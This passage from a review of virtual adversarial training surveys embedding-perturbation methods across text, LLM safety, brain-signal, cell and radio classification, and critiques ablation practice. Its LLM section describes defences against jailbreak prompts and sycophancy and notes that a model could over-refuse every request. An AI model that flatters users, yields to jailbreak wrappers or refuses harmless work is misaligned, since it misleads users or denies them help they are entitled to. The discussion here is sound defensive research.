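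This seems to contradict the image results, where VAT beat RPT in every early test. One possible reason is that SMART's perturbations are tiny, changing no number in an embedding by more than 0.00001. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per word piece, so the perturbation of a 50-piece sentence has a total length of at most about 0.002. A penalty that grows with the square of that length will be very small unless the model is extremely sensitive. Fine-tuning also uses dropout. If the clean and perturbed passes switch off different units, their predictions differ even without a perturbation, and the penalty then trains the model to be less sensitive to dropout, whichever direction the search picks. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment described here isolates the effect.

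*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the consistency penalty as well. It only adds uniform noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning a chatbot on example instructions and answers. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained on the Alpaca instructions, the share of answers that a language-model judge preferred to a reference model's rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. The judge tends to favour longer answers, and the noisy training produced longer ones, so part of the gain may be stylistic. Even so, random noise had a much larger effect here than any of the adversarial fine-tuning methods had shown.

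*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition system that judges the logic of an argument separately from its content. A version with FreeLB and a version with a KL penalty, which needs less computation, both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model, because its repeated forward passes multiplied the training time.

### Large language models and harmful requests

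Perturbing embeddings during training can help defend chatbots. People try to get harmful answers out of a chatbot by rewording a request or adding strange text to it, and searching for such prompts during training is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) instead shifts the embeddings of a harmful request in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model not to give that answer. The 2016 argument that nobody can type a shifted embedding still holds, but this training made five models with two to seven billion parameters much harder to break with real text attacks.

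In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) train models while perturbing their internal activations, searching for the shift that best brings out a specific unwanted behaviour. This made the models more resistant to attacks than an earlier defence that searched for adversarial prompts, and took far less computation.

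Both methods need someone to specify which answers are wrong, whereas VAT does not. If a model already gives a harmful answer to some request, VAT's penalty would train it to keep giving that answer when the request changes slightly. A model trained only against harmful answers could become perfectly robust by refusing every request. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add a second loss on ordinary helpful conversations, which plays the same role as the labelled loss in VAT, and they report that the models stayed useful. It is harder to tell how often such a model refuses harmless requests, because a general knowledge test does not measure this.

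*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), by Irpan, Turner and colleagues, describes a closer relative of VAT. The method trains a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue. The cue may be a hint of the user's opinion or a wrapper of text meant to bypass refusals. Like VAT, the method takes its target from the model itself, but people choose the alterations, so in that respect it resembles data augmentation more. The researchers compared matching the model's written responses with matching its internal activations. Both made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to the cues. The two reduced sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) equally well, but matching responses worked better against the wrappers. Training on the model's own current responses also avoids using old answers written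 for a weaker model.

### Brain signals, cells and radio signals

Three studies added VAT to classifiers of biological and radio data and also measured what happened without it.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Based Network with Optimization for Cross-Subject Motor Imagery Identification*, used recordings from 22 scalp electrodes to identify whether people were imagining moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. With 576 recordings from each of nine people, they trained on eight and tested on the ninth. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial dense graph convolutional networks for single-cell classification*, identified cell types from the activity of 1,000 genes per cell. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* classified radio signals by how they encode data, with one labelled example for each of 11 classes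 at each of 20 noise levels.

| Task | Labelled training data | Best rival | Full system | Without VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movements, 4 classes | 4,608 recordings | 55.39% | 63.56% | 62.01% |
| Blood cell types, 10 classes | about 16,000 cells | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Radio signals, 11 classes | 220 signals | 37.57% | 43.84% | 34.94% |

In the brain-signal study, one of the nine people improved by 4.77 points, which accounts for about a third of the average gain of 1.55 points from VAT. Changing the number of attention heads, a routine design choice, from eight to one or sixteen moved accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points, over half as much as removing VAT. Tan and colleagues also chose ε = 2 from a plot of the loss on the test data, which favours the version with VAT. The gain may well be real, but it's too small to be convincing without repeated runs.

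The researchers in the single-cell study trained on four fifths of the cells, all labelled, so the study doesn't test VAT with few labels. They also removed unlabelled cells beforehand, although VAT was designed to use unlabelled data. They ran the ablation on only one of their six datasets, which has 20,000 cells. The 1.6-point difference is 32 of the 2,000 cells held out for evaluation, roughly twice the standard error of a difference between two such scores. A regulariser ought to matter more on the smallest dataset, which has 1,886 cells, but there the full system beat its closest rival by 0.5 points, about one cell in the held-out tenth.

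The radio result looks much stronger, with a drop of 8.9 points, but the ablation removes both VAT's altered copy of the signal and a separate consistency penalty. The system trains without labels by asking the network to recognise that two altered copies of a signal belong together. VAT's search makes one copy, and hand-designed changes such as a phase rotation or a time shift make the other. The penalty keeps the network's representation of the VAT copy close to that of the original. In a sensitivity test, a run with the penalty's weight set to zero reached 38.38%, so the VAT copy alone added about 3.4 points and the penalty a further 5.5.

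Those figures are uncertain too. Accuracy was 41.78% with a penalty weight of 0.5, 43.84% with 0.6 and 41.04% with 0.7. The weight's true effect is unlikely to peak so sharply, so chance differences between runs probably amount to a point or two. In the same study, using two power iterations instead of one lowered accuracy to 41.71%, and using five lowered it to 40.82%. The researchers suggest that a more accurate search pushes signals across class boundaries, which would be a reason to prefer VAT's crude approximation. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments on photographs, more iterations had made no difference. With one labelled example per class and noise level, a drop of two to three points is only weak evidence on whether extra iterations reduce accuracy.

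None of the three studies compared VAT with random noise of the same size. The radio study's argument against random noise is that a random change is nearly always perpendicular to the sensitive direction, but this assumes the noise is no larger than VAT's perturbation. The same geometric objection applies to R3F, which adds random noise to text representations in far more dimensions, yet R3F performed about as well as SMART.

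### Time series from new people and devices

A classifier trained to recognise activities from one person's phone often fails on another person's. *CPDA* deals with this by training on labelled recordings from one source and unlabelled recordings from the other. It adds three terms to the labelled loss. One matches the two sources class by class, another rewards confident predictions that are spread over the classes, and the third is VAT's penalty on recordings from both sources. The evaluation covers 13 datasets, three network types and 30 other methods, with five runs for each pair of sources.

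That breadth is unusual, but it provides little evidence about VAT itself. The researchers tried VAT weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. They tried a weight of zero for the confidence term but not for VAT, so the search shows that the result is not very sensitive to the VAT weight, but not what VAT contributes.

A better clue comes from DIRT-T, a rival method from 2018 that combines VAT with entropy minimisation but does not use CPDA's class-by-class matching.

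| Data and network | Best of the other rivals | DIRT-T | CPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and watch activity, CNN | 79.88% | 80.11% | 81.82% |
| Phone and watch activity, ResNet | 67.98% | 67.89% | 67.79% |
| Phone and watch activity, TCN | 77.43% | 76.78% | 77.88% |
| Sleep stages, CNN | 73.09% | 73.48% | 74.39% |
| Sleep stages, ResNet | 53.56% | 52.37% | 53.27% |
| Sleep stages, TCN | 51.01% | 47.85% | 46.76% |

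DIRT-T, an eight-year-old method built around VAT, came within two points of CPDA, the newest method, in every row and beat it in two. Many methods without VAT were also close to CPDA. DIRT-T's reported results on hand gestures are far worse relative to CPDA's, but two of its three entries there exactly match another method's accuracy and F1 score, which suggests a copying error.

### Why ablations mislead

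Removing one part from a system can understate or overstate that part's value. On RTE, SMART's two terms overlap, so each looks almost worthless when the other is present. The brain-signal study shows the opposite problem. Tan and colleagues added attention layers, VAT and a global parameter search to EEGNet, a small existing network. Removing the attention layers cut accuracy by 19.43 points to about 44%. The remaining system was roughly EEGNet with VAT and the parameter search, yet it scored 7.4 points below plain EEGNet's 51.54%. Either those two additions harm EEGNet, or the remaining settings suited only the full system. In both cases, the 19-point fall exaggerates what attention adds. The 1.55 points for VAT come from the same kind of subtraction, and the study has no run that adds VAT to plain EEGNet.

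A fairer test would retune every version, including one with random noise and one with simple augmentations, and repeat each with different random seeds. The compute needed is manageable for a dataset of a few thousand examples. Tan and colleagues could have run this test with their small network and recordings from nine people, so limited compute doesn't fully explain why such tests are rare.

Selection adds to the problem, because researchers who propose a system usually keep a part only if it improves the score. Suppose that VAT has no effect on some task and that chance differences between versions with and without it have a standard deviation of one point. VAT will still appear to help in half of all attempts, with an average gain of 0.8 points in those attempts. If only these are published, VAT will seem to give small, consistent gains. The gains of 0.2 to 1.6 points in the SMART, brain-signal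 and single-cell ablations are close to what this would produce.

Virtual adversarial training has a less favourable record where researchers commit to reporting every result, as in the common benchmark that covered text and audio. Its failure on Rotten Tomatoes was published because the 2016 paper reported results on all five of its datasets.
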